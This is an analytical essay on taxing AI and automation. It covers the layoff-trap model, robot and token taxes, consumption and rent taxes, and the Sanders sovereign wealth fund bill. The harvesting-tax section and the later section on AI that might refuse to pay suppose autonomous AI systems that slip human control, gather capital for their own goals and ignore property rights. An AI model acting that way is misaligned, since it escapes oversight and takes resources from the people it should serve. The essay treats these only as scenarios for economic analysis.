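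This example measures money in wages, so w = 1. It assumes that AI costs 0.6 of a wage per task, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 40% of the income they lose. This gives s = 0.4 and ℓ = 0.3. There are five firms, and k = 1. The formulas hold only if N > ℓ/s and ℓ < s < k + ℓ/N, and these values meet both conditions, since 5 > 0.75 and 0.3 < 0.4 < 1.06. Without a tax, each firm automates 0.4 − 0.06, or 34% of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would automate only 10%. A tax of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of a wage per automated task would reduce automation to that level.

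| Situation | Tasks automated | Profit of a firm with 100 jobs, compared with no automation anywhere (in wages) |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm decides for itself | 34% | −2.4 |
| One firm abstains while the other four go to 34% | 0% at that firm | −8.2 for that firm |
| Tax of 0.24, revenue returned to firms in equal lump sums | 10% | +0.5 |
| Tax of 0.24, revenue kept by the government | 10% | −1.9 |

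Automation leaves every firm worse off than if none had automated, but a firm that holds back alone does even worse. An agreement to limit automation wouldn't last either. If all five firms promised to stop at 10%, any one of them could raise its gain from 0.5 to 3.4 wages by secretly going to 34%.

Competition makes the problem worse in this model. Without any tax, a monopolist would stop automating at 10%, because all the lost sales would be its own. Firms in a very crowded industry would go to almost 40%. Better AI also makes the problem worse. If AI produces more per task than a person does, each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm automates.

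Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then test the usual alternatives. A tax on profits has no effect on automation, because a firm that keeps 75% of its profit makes the same choices as one that keeps all of it. A universal basic income raises everyone's spending by a fixed amount but doesn't change what a firm saves or loses by automating one more task. Giving workers shares in their firms narrows the gap without closing it. Retraining also narrows it, by raising η.

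The robot-tax debate is confused because the name covers several different policies. Irwin and colleagues list five: a higher corporate tax rate, a charge on firms that automate and lay people off, an end to deductions for automation equipment, payroll tax reform, and taxes on the wealth of those who profit. The charge on layoffs, the loss of deductions and a cut in payroll tax would change what a firm gains by replacing a worker with automation. In the layoff-trap model, a higher corporate tax rate and a wealth tax would not, though they might have other benefits.

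The tax in the example equals 40% of the AI's price, several times the rates from the redistribution models. But the inputs are illustrative, and the 40% figure depends mostly on ℓ.

### Do lost wages mean lost demand?

The trap exists only if total spending on the firms' products falls when they automate. There are several reasons to doubt that it would fall as much as the model implies.

The size of the tax depends on η, the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover. If they recovered 80% instead of 40%, ℓ would drop to 0.1 and the tax to 0.08. With full recovery the tax would be zero, and if people moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, which would justify a subsidy. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank that opposes shifting taxes towards capital, points out that labour's share of US income mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023,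 despite enormous technological change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply with older research in which displaced workers suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

Both can be true, but ITIF's evidence is more relevant to demand. A dollar spent by an electrician whose pay went up adds as much to a shop's sales as a dollar spent by a clerk who lost a job. The losses of displaced workers are a good reason to help them, but the trap occurs only if wages as a whole fall.

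AI could cause a demand problem even though earlier technologies did not, and whether it does may depend on how fast firms can add equipment. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, wages rise by 2.8% because investors supply all the extra machinery that firms want and the economy grows. If the stock of machinery stays fixed, wages fall by 9% to 10% because displaced workers compete for the tasks that remain. The fixed-stock case best represents the short run, so a demand problem could last for some years and then fade. But the model assumes that everyone who wants a job finds one, which is a strong assumption when AI is displacing workers.

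The wages that a firm saves also go somewhere. In the example, 0.6 of each lost wage goes to the AI supplier, which pays engineers and buys electricity and chips. The rest goes to the firm's owners, apart from the cost of integration. The basic model counts none of this as demand for the industry's products. In an extension that lets owners spend part of their profits there, the trap disappears if they spend at least ℓ/s, which is 75% in the example. Few owners would spend that much in one industry. Across a whole economy, though, investment counts as spending too, and an AI company that puts its entire surplus into data centres is spending all of it. (If the supplier and the owners are abroad, much of the money does leave the country.)

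Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. They are right about the lost wages, but a model of the whole economy would also have to include spending by AI suppliers and owners, as well as a central bank, since central banks usually respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates.

Another problem is that the model measures harm by adding up wages and profits, which leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. In the model, each firm produces the same quantity however much it automates, and the price falls until everything sells. Lost spending therefore makes goods cheaper without reducing production, and customers who still have their incomes get more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge leaving out this gain in the case where AI raises output, but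 the basic version leaves it out too.

They also say that mass layoffs together with falling profits would be evidence of something like the trap, because technology that cuts costs normally raises profits and the combination would be hard to explain otherwise. They would look for it in industries with many competitors and capable AI, such as customer support, where Salesforce alone replaced 4,000 support workers. They concede that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. Until it does, the trap is a coherent possibility but not a basis for setting a tax rate.

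### Steering inventors towards tools that help workers

A tax on using automation also changes which technologies are worth inventing. If it makes software that replaces accountants more expensive to use, developers have more reason to build software that makes accountants faster. Without such a tax, developers have little reason to consider wages, because they earn the same whether a customer buys their product to cut jobs or to help staff.

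In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz work out when a government should steer innovation. They favour innovations that raise the demand for labour, especially that of poorly paid workers. Steering is worth more where the safety net works badly, because a government that could compensate everyone cheaply would want only the most productive technology.

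Suppose a developer can build either a tool that replaces bookkeepers or one that assists them. The replacing tool earns £2 million a year more, but bookkeepers' wages are 5% higher with the assisting tool. If bookkeepers earn £100 million in total, that 5% is worth £5 million, so a tax that leads the developer to build the assisting tool gains them more than the £2 million given up. If AI has already cut their total wages to £20 million, the 5% is worth only £1 million. The government would then do better to let the developer build the replacing tool, take the extra £2 million in tax and give it to the bookkeepers. The two policies are equally good when wages total £40 million. If every £1 that reaches a bookkeeper costs the economy £1.30, because taxes and benefits discourage work, that break-even point drops to about £31 million.

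Korinek and Stiglitz find such a threshold. As technology devalues labour, steering at first becomes more useful, because an extra pound matters more to poorer workers. Past a critical point it becomes less useful, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Steering is therefore least useful in the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear most, in which human work is worth very little. But it might delay that future and keep wages as people's main income for longer.

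A tax on automation is hard to target in practice because the same AI model can often either help workers or replace them. One law firm might use it to let ten lawyers handle more cases, while another uses it to cut its lawyers from ten to six. The customer makes that choice after the developer has built the model, so a tax on developers would hit both uses. A charge on firms that automate would be better targeted, but someone would have to establish why each job disappeared.

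Governments have more control over AI where they are the customer, and *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* gives a budgetary reason to use that control. AI that helps teachers prepare lessons or doctors diagnose patients makes public services cheaper and shrinks the deficit. Replacing those workers also makes services cheaper, but it moves income from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. In the paper's main scenario for the EU, the lost tax revenue exceeds the savings as long as services keep up with demand.

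There is little real-world evidence on taxing automation. South Korea's policy on tax credits for automation is the closest thing to a trial, and Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that it might be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

### A tax that follows wages

Jonathan Choi of Washington University and Paul Connell of the University of Wisconsin note that nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more valuable. Even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree. A tax designed for the first case would lose much of AI's benefit in the second, while a permanent subsidy would work badly if AI mostly replaces workers. Choi and Connell therefore propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise, instead of setting a permanent tax or subsidy, according to TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*. Of the policies they compare in a model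 of worker automation, only this one improves welfare in both cases.

Under this proposal, Congress would first remove the gap between taxes on labour and taxes on capital. It would then create a national sales tax on the use of AI, with a rate that could be negative. An independent labour-market body would link the rate to real wages or to the unemployment that AI causes.

The law has political as well as economic appeal. People who expect mass unemployment and people who expect a boom can both support it, because each group thinks the law will produce the policy they want.

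The rule's main weakness is that real wages are an unreliable signal. They fall when energy prices jump, and average wages rise when a recession eliminates low-paid jobs, so the independent body would have to estimate how much of any change AI had caused. Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls and the deficit grows, as happens in the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, where the deficit grows by nearly 1% of value added. Under the rule, the government would then be subsidising AI while its budget worsened and AI owners took a larger share of the economy. The rule protects workers' pay reasonably well, but it does nothing about the balance of power between citizens and owners.

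### Who wants the tax

American politicians who want to tax AI talk more about what the revenue could fund than about changing how firms behave. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) summarises a plan that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, set out in Time magazine in May 2026. Warren wants an excise tax on data centres' energy use, a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations. Her main argument is that AI will widen economic disparities and that the revenue could pay for universal health care, education and a guaranteed good job for every American.

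Taxing wealth, profits and AI's energy use is a coherent way to share the gains from automation, but it would do less to slow the replacement of workers. A wealth tax and a minimum tax on profits would barely affect whether a firm hires another clerk or uses AI instead. An energy tax would make AI more expensive, but it would apply the same rate to a model that looks for new medicines as to one that replaces call-centre workers. Electricity is easy to meter, however, and Virginia's lawmakers have already approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

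Gates now puts more weight on incentives. In August 2026 he called for taxes on both robots and AI tokens, arguing that "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Pringle, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, 2026). MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts effective US tax rates at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment.

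Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants a tax on tokens, and Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, would tax commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites inequality as the reason for a tax and warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed one, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob." Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad," but fellow Republican Mike Rounds fears that a tax would slow American development and send it abroad.

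A tax also has a procedural advantage over other kinds of AI law. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, is interested in taxing technology companies to fund wage security for people who lose their jobs to AI, according to an aide cited by Roll Call. This plan comes the closest of these to the layoff-trap model. Replacing lost wages raises η directly, so it would shrink the demand problem even if the tax did not discourage automation.

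## The case for taxing consumption and rents first, and AI capital later

A robot tax or a token tax on business customers raises the cost of producing things. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, think governments should collect the money elsewhere. They would tax what households buy, tax economic rents, and leave firms' AI alone for now. They would tax AI capital itself only if AI systems came to absorb most of the economy's resources. The paper supplies the theory behind their Brookings article. (Korinek has since joined Anthropic's economic research team, on leave from the University of Virginia.)

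The argument concerns transformative AI, meaning machines that can do essentially all valuable work, including physical tasks. In the paper's Stage 1, human labour loses its role in production, but people still consume most of what the economy makes. In Stage 2, AI systems also use up most of the output, for purposes that give people nothing to consume. Korinek and Lockwood present both stages as possibilities to prepare for, not as forecasts.

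People in the Stage 1 model differ in how much they can earn and how much wealth they start with. They choose how much to work, spend and save over an endless future. The government can tax wages, spending, income from capital and starting wealth, each at a single, constant rate, and it shares out the revenue in equal payments. The model has no foreign countries, and capital earns only the normal return until land and monopolies are added.

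### Why a tax on spending reaches wealth

Suppose a government adds a 25% tax to everything households buy. Someone with £100 can now buy £80 of goods and pays £20 in tax. If the government had taken 20% of the £100 instead of taxing spending, the person could also have bought £80 of goods. In general, a consumption tax at a constant rate t has the same effect as a tax of t/(1 + t) on the money that pays for the spending.

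The proof compares lifetime budgets. Valued in today's money, everything a household ever spends, tax included, equals its starting wealth plus its wages and government payments:

(1 + t) × purchases = wealth + wages + payments

A household facing a consumption tax at rate t can consume only 1/(1 + t) of its resources, the same share it would keep after a tax of t/(1 + t) on them. A permanent 25% consumption tax therefore matches a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth, if government payments also shrink by a fifth. The main difference is that the levy brings in money at once, so the government would have to invest it to cover later years.

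A consumption tax is useful against concentrated AI wealth because it is also a hidden levy on wealth. A founder who holds £10 billion of AI shares owes nothing under a tax on wages, but a 25% consumption tax cuts what the shares can buy by a fifth. Unfortunately, it does the same to a pensioner who saved out of already-taxed wages. Korinek and Lockwood don't rely on an open levy on wealth, because it would look like expropriation and people would expect another one. They acknowledge that an unexpected rise in consumption tax is a levy on wealth too.

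A consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving intact. At 5% interest, £100 grows to £105 in a year and buys £84 of goods after the 25% tax, 5% more than the £80 it would buy today. A tax on interest takes a larger share the longer people save. If the government takes 20% of wages and then 20% of the interest, £100 of wages saved for 30 years buys £259 of goods, a quarter less than the £346 it would buy if only wages were taxed.

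For this reason, the best tax rate on the normal return to capital in the model is zero. The government can replace a tax on that return by raising the consumption tax and adjusting the tax on wages to keep the reward for work the same. A worker who produces £100 and pays 40% tax on wages can buy £60 of goods. With a 25% tax on wages and a 25% consumption tax, the worker can still buy £60 of goods. Everyone in the model can be at least as well off after the change.

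In practice, some people would lose. Households that cannot borrow or afford to save would pay higher prices without benefiting from a better return on savings. The proof also assumes that everyone's earning power, relative to other people's, stays the same for life. Korinek and Lockwood state this assumption in their appendix, and it seriously limits the result because AI might displace workers halfway through their careers.

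### The ceiling on labour taxes

Taxing wages could work almost as well as taxing consumption while people earn substantial wages. Irwin and colleagues quote a ceiling on labour-tax revenue that comes from this model, and its derivation shows why taxing wages would no longer work almost as well once people earned little from them.

If α is capital's share of income, wages make up 1 − α of output, so a tax on them at rate τ collects (1 − α)τ of output. But a higher rate makes people work less. If labour supply falls by ε% for each 1% cut in take-home pay, output falls in proportion to (1 − τ) raised to the power ε(1 − α). Revenue peaks when τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), at which point it equals

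(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)) of output.

With ε at 0.5 and capital's share at 35%, the peak rate is 75% and the revenue is 49% of output. If capital's share rises to 90%, the peak rate rises to 95%, but revenue falls to 9.5% of output.

Both ceilings are percentages of output after the tax has reduced it. With capital's share at 35%, a 75% tax cuts output by 37%, so the 49% ceiling equals only 31% of what the country would have produced without the tax. The formula also holds the stock of capital fixed, but firms would probably invest less if fewer people worked.

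A smaller share could still be more money. If AI made the economy ten times larger, 9.5% of it would be almost twice as much as 49% of today's output. Governments could therefore still have enough money for the services they now provide, but the formula shows that they could no longer use wage taxes to share out most of what the economy produces.

### An economy without wages

In the extreme version of Stage 1, nobody earns a wage and people differ only in what they own. A high enough consumption tax could then make everybody's living standards almost equal.

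Suppose two people live off capital, one spending £90,000 a year and the other £10,000. The government sets a consumption tax of t and divides the revenue equally between them. Each person can then buy 1/(1 + t) of what they bought before, plus t/(1 + t) of the £50,000 average. With a 100% tax, they consume £70,000 and £30,000. With a 900% tax, they consume £54,000 and £46,000. The richer person still has good reason to invest, because the tax will be the same next year.

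A 900% consumption tax would probably fail, because people would smuggle, trade in cash and make more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all other US taxes, because taxes come to a quarter of GDP and consumption is roughly two thirds of income. If AI owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to one third of income, the rate would have to double to 75%.

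The economic cost of a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 40% tax does about four times as much damage as a 20% tax. At high rates, taxing some goods more than others becomes worthwhile. A uniform consumption tax raises the price of a dishwasher but does not tax washing up by hand, so it pushes people towards chores. The government can reduce this bias by taxing the goods that go with time-consuming activities more heavily. It could also tax digital services, which are easy to monitor, more heavily than goods that people can sell on the black market. If the government cannot raise the consumption tax any further, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return to capital as a second-best way to redistribute.

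Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that such refinements are worth the trouble, because if AI makes society rich, fairly low consumption taxes can fund the government with little distortion. That seems right if the aim is to fund public services. A government that also wants to equalise incomes when a few people own nearly everything needs high rates.

### Why firms' AI should go untaxed

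Production efficiency is the principle that taxes should not distort how firms produce. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, it holds even for a government that cares a great deal about equality.

Suppose a law firm can review a household's contract with £90 of AI or with £100 of other resources. A 20% tax on the AI raises its price to £108, so the firm chooses the other method. The review then uses an extra £10 of resources, and the government collects nothing. If the government instead taxes the household's bill at 20%, the firm still uses the AI, and the government collects £18 on a £90 bill.

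Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing hardware to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. The comparison fits their Stage 1 model, where more capital means more for people to consume, but it depends on the government being able to share the gains by other means. Where the government can't do so efficiently, a tax on machines may be worth some lost output, as Rebelo and colleagues found, and as Korinek found in work with Joseph Stiglitz. Production efficiency is a good default for raising revenue, but it is not enough to decide how to protect workers whose wages are falling.

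### Land, monopoly profits and the cash-flow tax

A tax on rent avoids the trade-off between revenue and investment, because people would make the same decisions without the rent. Suppose a field is worth £1 million, and a new publicly funded grid connection raises its value to £5 million as a site for a data centre. The government can tax most of that gain, and the field will still be available to build on. A similar tax on the data centre's normal return would mean fewer data centres.

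In Korinek and Lockwood's extended model, production needs both ordinary capital and something in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare-earth deposits or datasets that no one can replicate. Taxing these fixed resources is as good as taxing consumption, and better than taxing capital in general. If the government can't separate the rent these earn from the normal return on capital and has to tax both at one rate, the best rate is higher than it would be without rent, because the part of the tax that falls on rent does no harm.

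Monopoly profit is also rent. Compute taxes would discourage investment, but Korinek and Lockwood do not object to taxing chip-makers' profits above the normal return. They also suggest windfall taxes, or stricter competition policy, which would turn the rent into lower prices for customers.

Taxes on rents raise little today, partly because capital as a whole earns only about a third of income. They would become more valuable as capital's share grew. But rent is easy to misidentify. For example, the known deposits of a rare earth are fixed, yet a heavy tax on them would stop companies from looking for more.

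A cash-flow tax is designed to tax rents without anyone having to identify them. Firms deduct the full amount of an investment immediately, which exempts the normal return, but they can't deduct interest. If they could, the government would be subsidizing borrowing. Suppose a firm borrows £100 at 5% to buy chips that return £105. At a 25% tax rate, deducting the chips saves it £25 now. Next year it would deduct £5 of interest and pay £25 in tax on the remaining £100. The government would have lent the firm £25 for a year without interest. Korinek and Lockwood note that present law, which often combines accelerated deductions with deductible interest, can tax investment at a negative rate.

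Losses are harder to handle. In a simple example, two start-ups each spend £100 training an AI model. One fails and the other earns £210, so their combined return is 5%, assumed here to be the normal return.

| | Investors put in (£) | Investors get back (£) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 200.00 | 210.00 | 5% |
| 25% tax, both start-ups receive a £25 refund at the outset | 150.00 | 157.50 | 5% |
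| 25% tax, no refunds, the successful one deducts its £100 later | 200.00 | 182.50 | −9% |

The refunds keep the tax from discouraging risky investment, but they require the government to send cheques to failing companies and catch those that invent their losses. Without refunds, the successful start-up is taxed as if it had earned a huge rent, when its profit only made up for the other one's failure. AI companies' profits raise this problem because investors backed many laboratories before anyone knew which would succeed.

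*Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary on a site that promotes land taxes, points out that the paper it summarizes sorts AI taxes by whether they resemble taxes on consumption or on capital, rather than by whether they fall on rent. None of these taxes falls as purely on rent as a land tax does. The criticism is fair, though a land tax would miss most of the profit of a company whose main assets are chips and software.

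### Harvesting AI capital

Consumption taxes raise little revenue when there is little consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood suggest two ways this could happen. A few people who already have all they want might own the AI industry and reinvest nearly everything, or AI systems might pursue goals of their own and gather resources to achieve them. Either way, people could share in the output only if the government taxed the capital itself. The government would have to decide how much to take each year, since taking less would let the capital grow faster.

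In the model, an AI entity owns all the capital, K. It spends part of the output on its own projects, which give people nothing and which the government cannot tax. For every £1 of capital, £G then remains, including the capital that has not worn out. The government takes a share τ of this and gives it to people to consume, and the AI entity reinvests the rest:

- People consume τGK this year.
- Next year's capital is (1 − τ)GK.

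A higher tax gives people more now but makes the capital grow more slowly. Korinek and Lockwood measure well-being by the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People also value the future less than the present, weighting each year's well-being at β times the previous year's. If β is 0.96, well-being next year counts 96% as much as well-being now.

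Capital after n years is K × [(1 − τ)G]ⁿ. The parts of total well-being that depend on the tax are therefore

ln τ × (1 + β + β² + …) + ln(1 − τ) × (β + 2β² + 3β³ + …).

The sums in brackets equal 1/(1 − β) and β/(1 − β)². At the best tax rate, a small increase adds as much well-being through the term in ln τ as it removes through the term in ln(1 − τ):

1 / [τ(1 − β)] = β / [(1 − τ)(1 − β)²]

This simplifies to (1 − β)(1 − τ) = βτ, which gives τ = 1 − β. With β at 0.96, the best tax is 4%. This rate depends only on people's patience, not on the AI's productivity or goals.

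The 4% tax is heavier than it sounds because it applies to the whole stock of capital, not just to profit. Suppose the AI entity starts with £1,000 billion of capital and has £1,200 billion after paying for its own projects. The tax takes £48 billion, which is 24% of the £200 billion gain. If there were no gain, it would still take £40 billion, whereas a profit tax would take nothing.

The best tax is independent of productivity only when utility is logarithmic. Korinek and Lockwood give a more general formula, τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1), in which σ measures how willing people are to wait for consumption. They consider values below 1 the most realistic. At those values, people who know that growth will make them much richer want more of the money now. With σ at 0.5 and G at 1.2, as in the example, the best tax is about 11%.

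| | 4% tax | 11% tax |
|---|---|---|
| People's consumption in the first year | £48 billion | £127 billion |
| Yearly growth of AI capital and of people's consumption | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Tax as a share of the first year's gain | 24% | 63% |

The lower tax doesn't give people more than the higher one until the fourteenth year after the first. A modest change in assumptions therefore almost triples the rate, so neither figure is firm enough to recommend.

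The model leaves out most of what would make such a tax difficult. The AI entity cannot move its capital to another country, hide it, relabel investment as one of its own untaxable projects, or lobby. The government keeps nothing for itself and never changes the rate. One representative person stands for all of humanity, so the model does not address who gets the money. It also gives no weight to the AI's own welfare. People own no capital and live entirely on the tax. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, this is a pure rentier state, and the model assumes that the state treats people well.

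The harvesting formula would also suit an AI system run by a charity or government for humanity's benefit. The AI would spend nothing on its own projects, pay out 1 − β of its resources each year, and reinvest the rest.

### Sorting the AI taxes

Korinek and Lockwood use the two stages to judge the AI taxes that others have proposed. Taxes on what households buy suit Stage 1, while taxes on what firms use to produce suit Stage 2, or serve as a fallback if the government cannot raise enough by taxing consumption.

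| Proposal | What it would tax | Stage | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Text, images and other AI output | 1 | Charge final users through VAT and exempt businesses |
| Digital services tax | Subscriptions to AI services | 1 | Make it part of VAT |
| Robot services tax | Cleaning, care or delivery by robots | 1 | Collect it when the household receives the service |
| Compute tax | Chips and computing power | Mainly 2 | Exempt AI development and tax autonomous AI entities |
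| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly 2 | Tax only robots that autonomous AI systems own |

The Stage 1 taxes add little in a country with VAT. A household's AI subscription can already carry VAT, so a separate token tax makes sense only if the government wants to tax AI more heavily than other goods and services. The advice matters more for the US, which would need to adopt a VAT or a national sales tax to follow it.

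Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect revenue from token taxes to fade. Once AI can do every essential task, they argue, software will be plentiful and physical capital such as chips and robots will be scarce, so almost all income will go to hardware owners. A token tax would at first reduce inequality, perhaps more than a general capital tax, but would eventually have little left to tax. Their model separates software income from hardware income, but the price of a token includes the cost of running the chips, so a tax on that price would keep more of its base than they suggest.

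Moving between the stages would be awkward. In Stage 1 the government should let companies deduct the cost of their chips, which exempts the normal return from tax, but in Stage 2 it should tax that return. Korinek and Lockwood think the corporate income tax could provide the legal framework, but the government would have to remove deductions that companies had spent years getting used to. They don't name a statistic that would trigger the change. Investors who expected the change would also invest less beforehand, which weakens the promise of light taxes that the Stage 1 advice depends on.

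For now, Korinek and Lockwood advise shifting taxes from labour to consumption, adapting consumption taxes to digital services, and developing the ability to identify rents. In the working paper, they call early preparation preferable to reacting after a crisis, but in the book version they call it only an alternative. They also recommend public stakes in AI companies and voluntary profit-sharing promises as insurance.

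### Owners who never spend

The obvious objection to a consumption tax is that it collects little from an AI owner who reinvests most of their income. Under a 25% tax, someone who earns £1 billion and spends £10 million, including the tax, pays £2 million, or 0.2% of their income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that if machines did all the work, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. Growiec and colleagues think a consumption tax suits the transition but may fail once AI can do everything.

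Part of the answer is that the postponed tax grows while the owner waits, as it does with expensing. Law professor Edward McCaffery goes further in *The Meaning of Capital in the 21st Century* (2016). He accepts that a few people will own most of the capital and proposes a progressive tax on what they spend, so that private ownership does less social harm. On this view, a fortune that stays invested benefits everyone by funding factories, and the owner gains a private advantage only when spending it on something like a yacht.

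Taxing consumption first works if wealth matters only for what it buys. In *A Simpler Theory of Optimal Capital Taxation*, Saez and Stantcheva (2016) build a model in which people also value wealth for its own sake, and the best tax on capital need not be zero. Wealth can also give AI owners political influence that no tax on household spending will touch, for example when they buy a newspaper as an investment or threaten to move a data centre. Taxing consumption also requires measuring it, and Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023) argue in *Rethinking capital and wealth taxation* that both income and consumption are difficult to define and measure for the very wealthy.

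Korinek and Lockwood can reply that owners who never spend are one way an economy enters Stage 2, when their plan would tax capital too. They therefore disagree with their critics mostly about timing. But their stages come one after the other, whereas in a real economy a few AI companies could already behave as in Stage 2 while most industries were still in Stage 1.

Countries without AI companies could have the problem from the start, because foreign owners don't pay the local consumption tax, as *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* shows for Europe. Growiec and colleagues observe that it makes no difference to the people of such a country whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains. Their government can tax what residents spend on AI, but the capital it would need to tax is abroad.

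### Poorer households

Consumption taxes are regressive. They take a larger share of income from poorer households, because those households spend a larger share of their income. Suppose one household earns £20,000 and spends it all, and another earns £200,000 and spends half. If a 25% consumption tax is added to prices, a fifth of what each household spends is tax. The first pays £4,000, or 20% of its income, and the second pays £20,000, or 10%.

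The usual reply is to send some of the money back. A rebate of £4,000 to each household leaves the poorer one paying nothing overall and the richer one paying £16,000, or 8% of its income. The government keeps £16,000 of the £24,000 it collected. If it instead returned all the money in equal shares, the poorer household would gain £8,000 overall. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want people to judge the tax together with the payments it funds.

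They also mention a consumption tax with higher rates for households that spend more. Households would report their income, subtract what they saved and pay tax on the difference. Borrowing would count as negative saving, so someone who borrowed £1 million against AI shares and spent it would owe tax on the £1 million. This would close one way shareholders now avoid income tax. But the tax authority would have to track everyone's savings and debts, which it doesn't have to do for VAT.

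Rebates are a good answer in theory, and their arithmetic isn't in dispute, but they are politically vulnerable. The tax is permanent and automatic, while each new government can cut the rebate, and people with no wages would have little leverage to defend it.

### Legitimacy and displaced workers

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, agrees that governments will probably tax consumption more, but he sees this as a smaller change than Korinek and Lockwood do. Most rich countries have a VAT, and the American income tax already exempts many kinds of saving, so for most households it resembles a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood have since taken up this point and write that existing tax systems may be fairly well placed for the shift.

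Weinzierl disagrees more sharply about capital. Standard theory evaluates taxes only by their effect on people's well-being, but Weinzierl argues that taxes also legitimise the political and economic system. Most countries tax dividends, interest and capital gains even though many theorists advise against it, perhaps because voters would not accept a system in which owners paid nothing. If AI made a few owners vastly richer, this reason for taxing capital would grow stronger, and in a world of plenty, losing some investment to the tax would matter less.

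The argument explains government policy better than the model does. But it gives no tax rate, and Weinzierl doesn't measure how much legitimacy a capital tax adds. A visible tax on rents might satisfy voters at a lower cost. Korinek and Lockwood's own theory also allows some capital tax when governments cannot raise consumption taxes far enough, and public anger at untaxed owners could be one reason they can't.

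Weinzierl thinks the bigger task is to help the people who lose their jobs. The model gives everyone an equal payment, in effect a universal basic income, because it has no tool more flexible than that. Weinzierl doubts that such a payment would help societies adjust and suggests negative tax rates on work instead. For example, the government might add £10 an hour to a job that the market values at £3, if the job gave people meaning or used a distinctively human talent. Weinzierl also suggests public investment in new fields such as space.

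In a footnote, Korinek and Lockwood cite an earlier paper by Korinek, which found that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to take a job. If people simply enjoy working, they will do it without the payment. But work may also connect people with each other and keep politics stable, which benefits others, and workers may not realise how much they depend on the structure it gives their days. If those effects are large, the finding supports Weinzierl.

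### AI that might refuse to pay

Weinzierl also asks why an AI system beyond human control would let anyone tax it. The harvesting model assumes that the AI entity takes the tax rate as given and pays. This is reasonable if a few rich people own the AI, or if a government or charity runs it. It is much less plausible if an AI system has gathered most of the world's capital for its own goals, and Weinzierl suspects that taxation would mean little by then.

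Growiec and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In the first, autonomous AI systems would respect human property and build up their own capital alongside it. People would keep an income from what they owned, but their share of the economy would shrink towards zero. In the second, the AI systems would ignore property rights, take everything and decide what people received, if anything. A harvesting tax could work in the first case if the AI systems also obeyed tax law, but in the second no one could enforce it.

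## The case for public ownership and broad taxes on capital

Korinek and Lockwood would leave AI capital untaxed until late in the transition, but by then its owners might be too powerful to tax. Others want the public to own that capital, or the government to tax it heavily, much sooner. If machines earn most of the income, their owners receive it and decide what the machines do. Taxes on wages and household spending do little to change either.

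### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own shares. A sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund) would hold the shares. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

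The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. Both chip-makers and model developers would therefore owe the tax. "AI services" means developing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Amazon, for example, would have to split its shops from its AI data centres.

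A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the fund, which would then own half of the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares. If some shares carried extra votes, the fund would get half of those too. Whenever the company later issued a share to an investor or an employee, it would also have to issue one to the fund.

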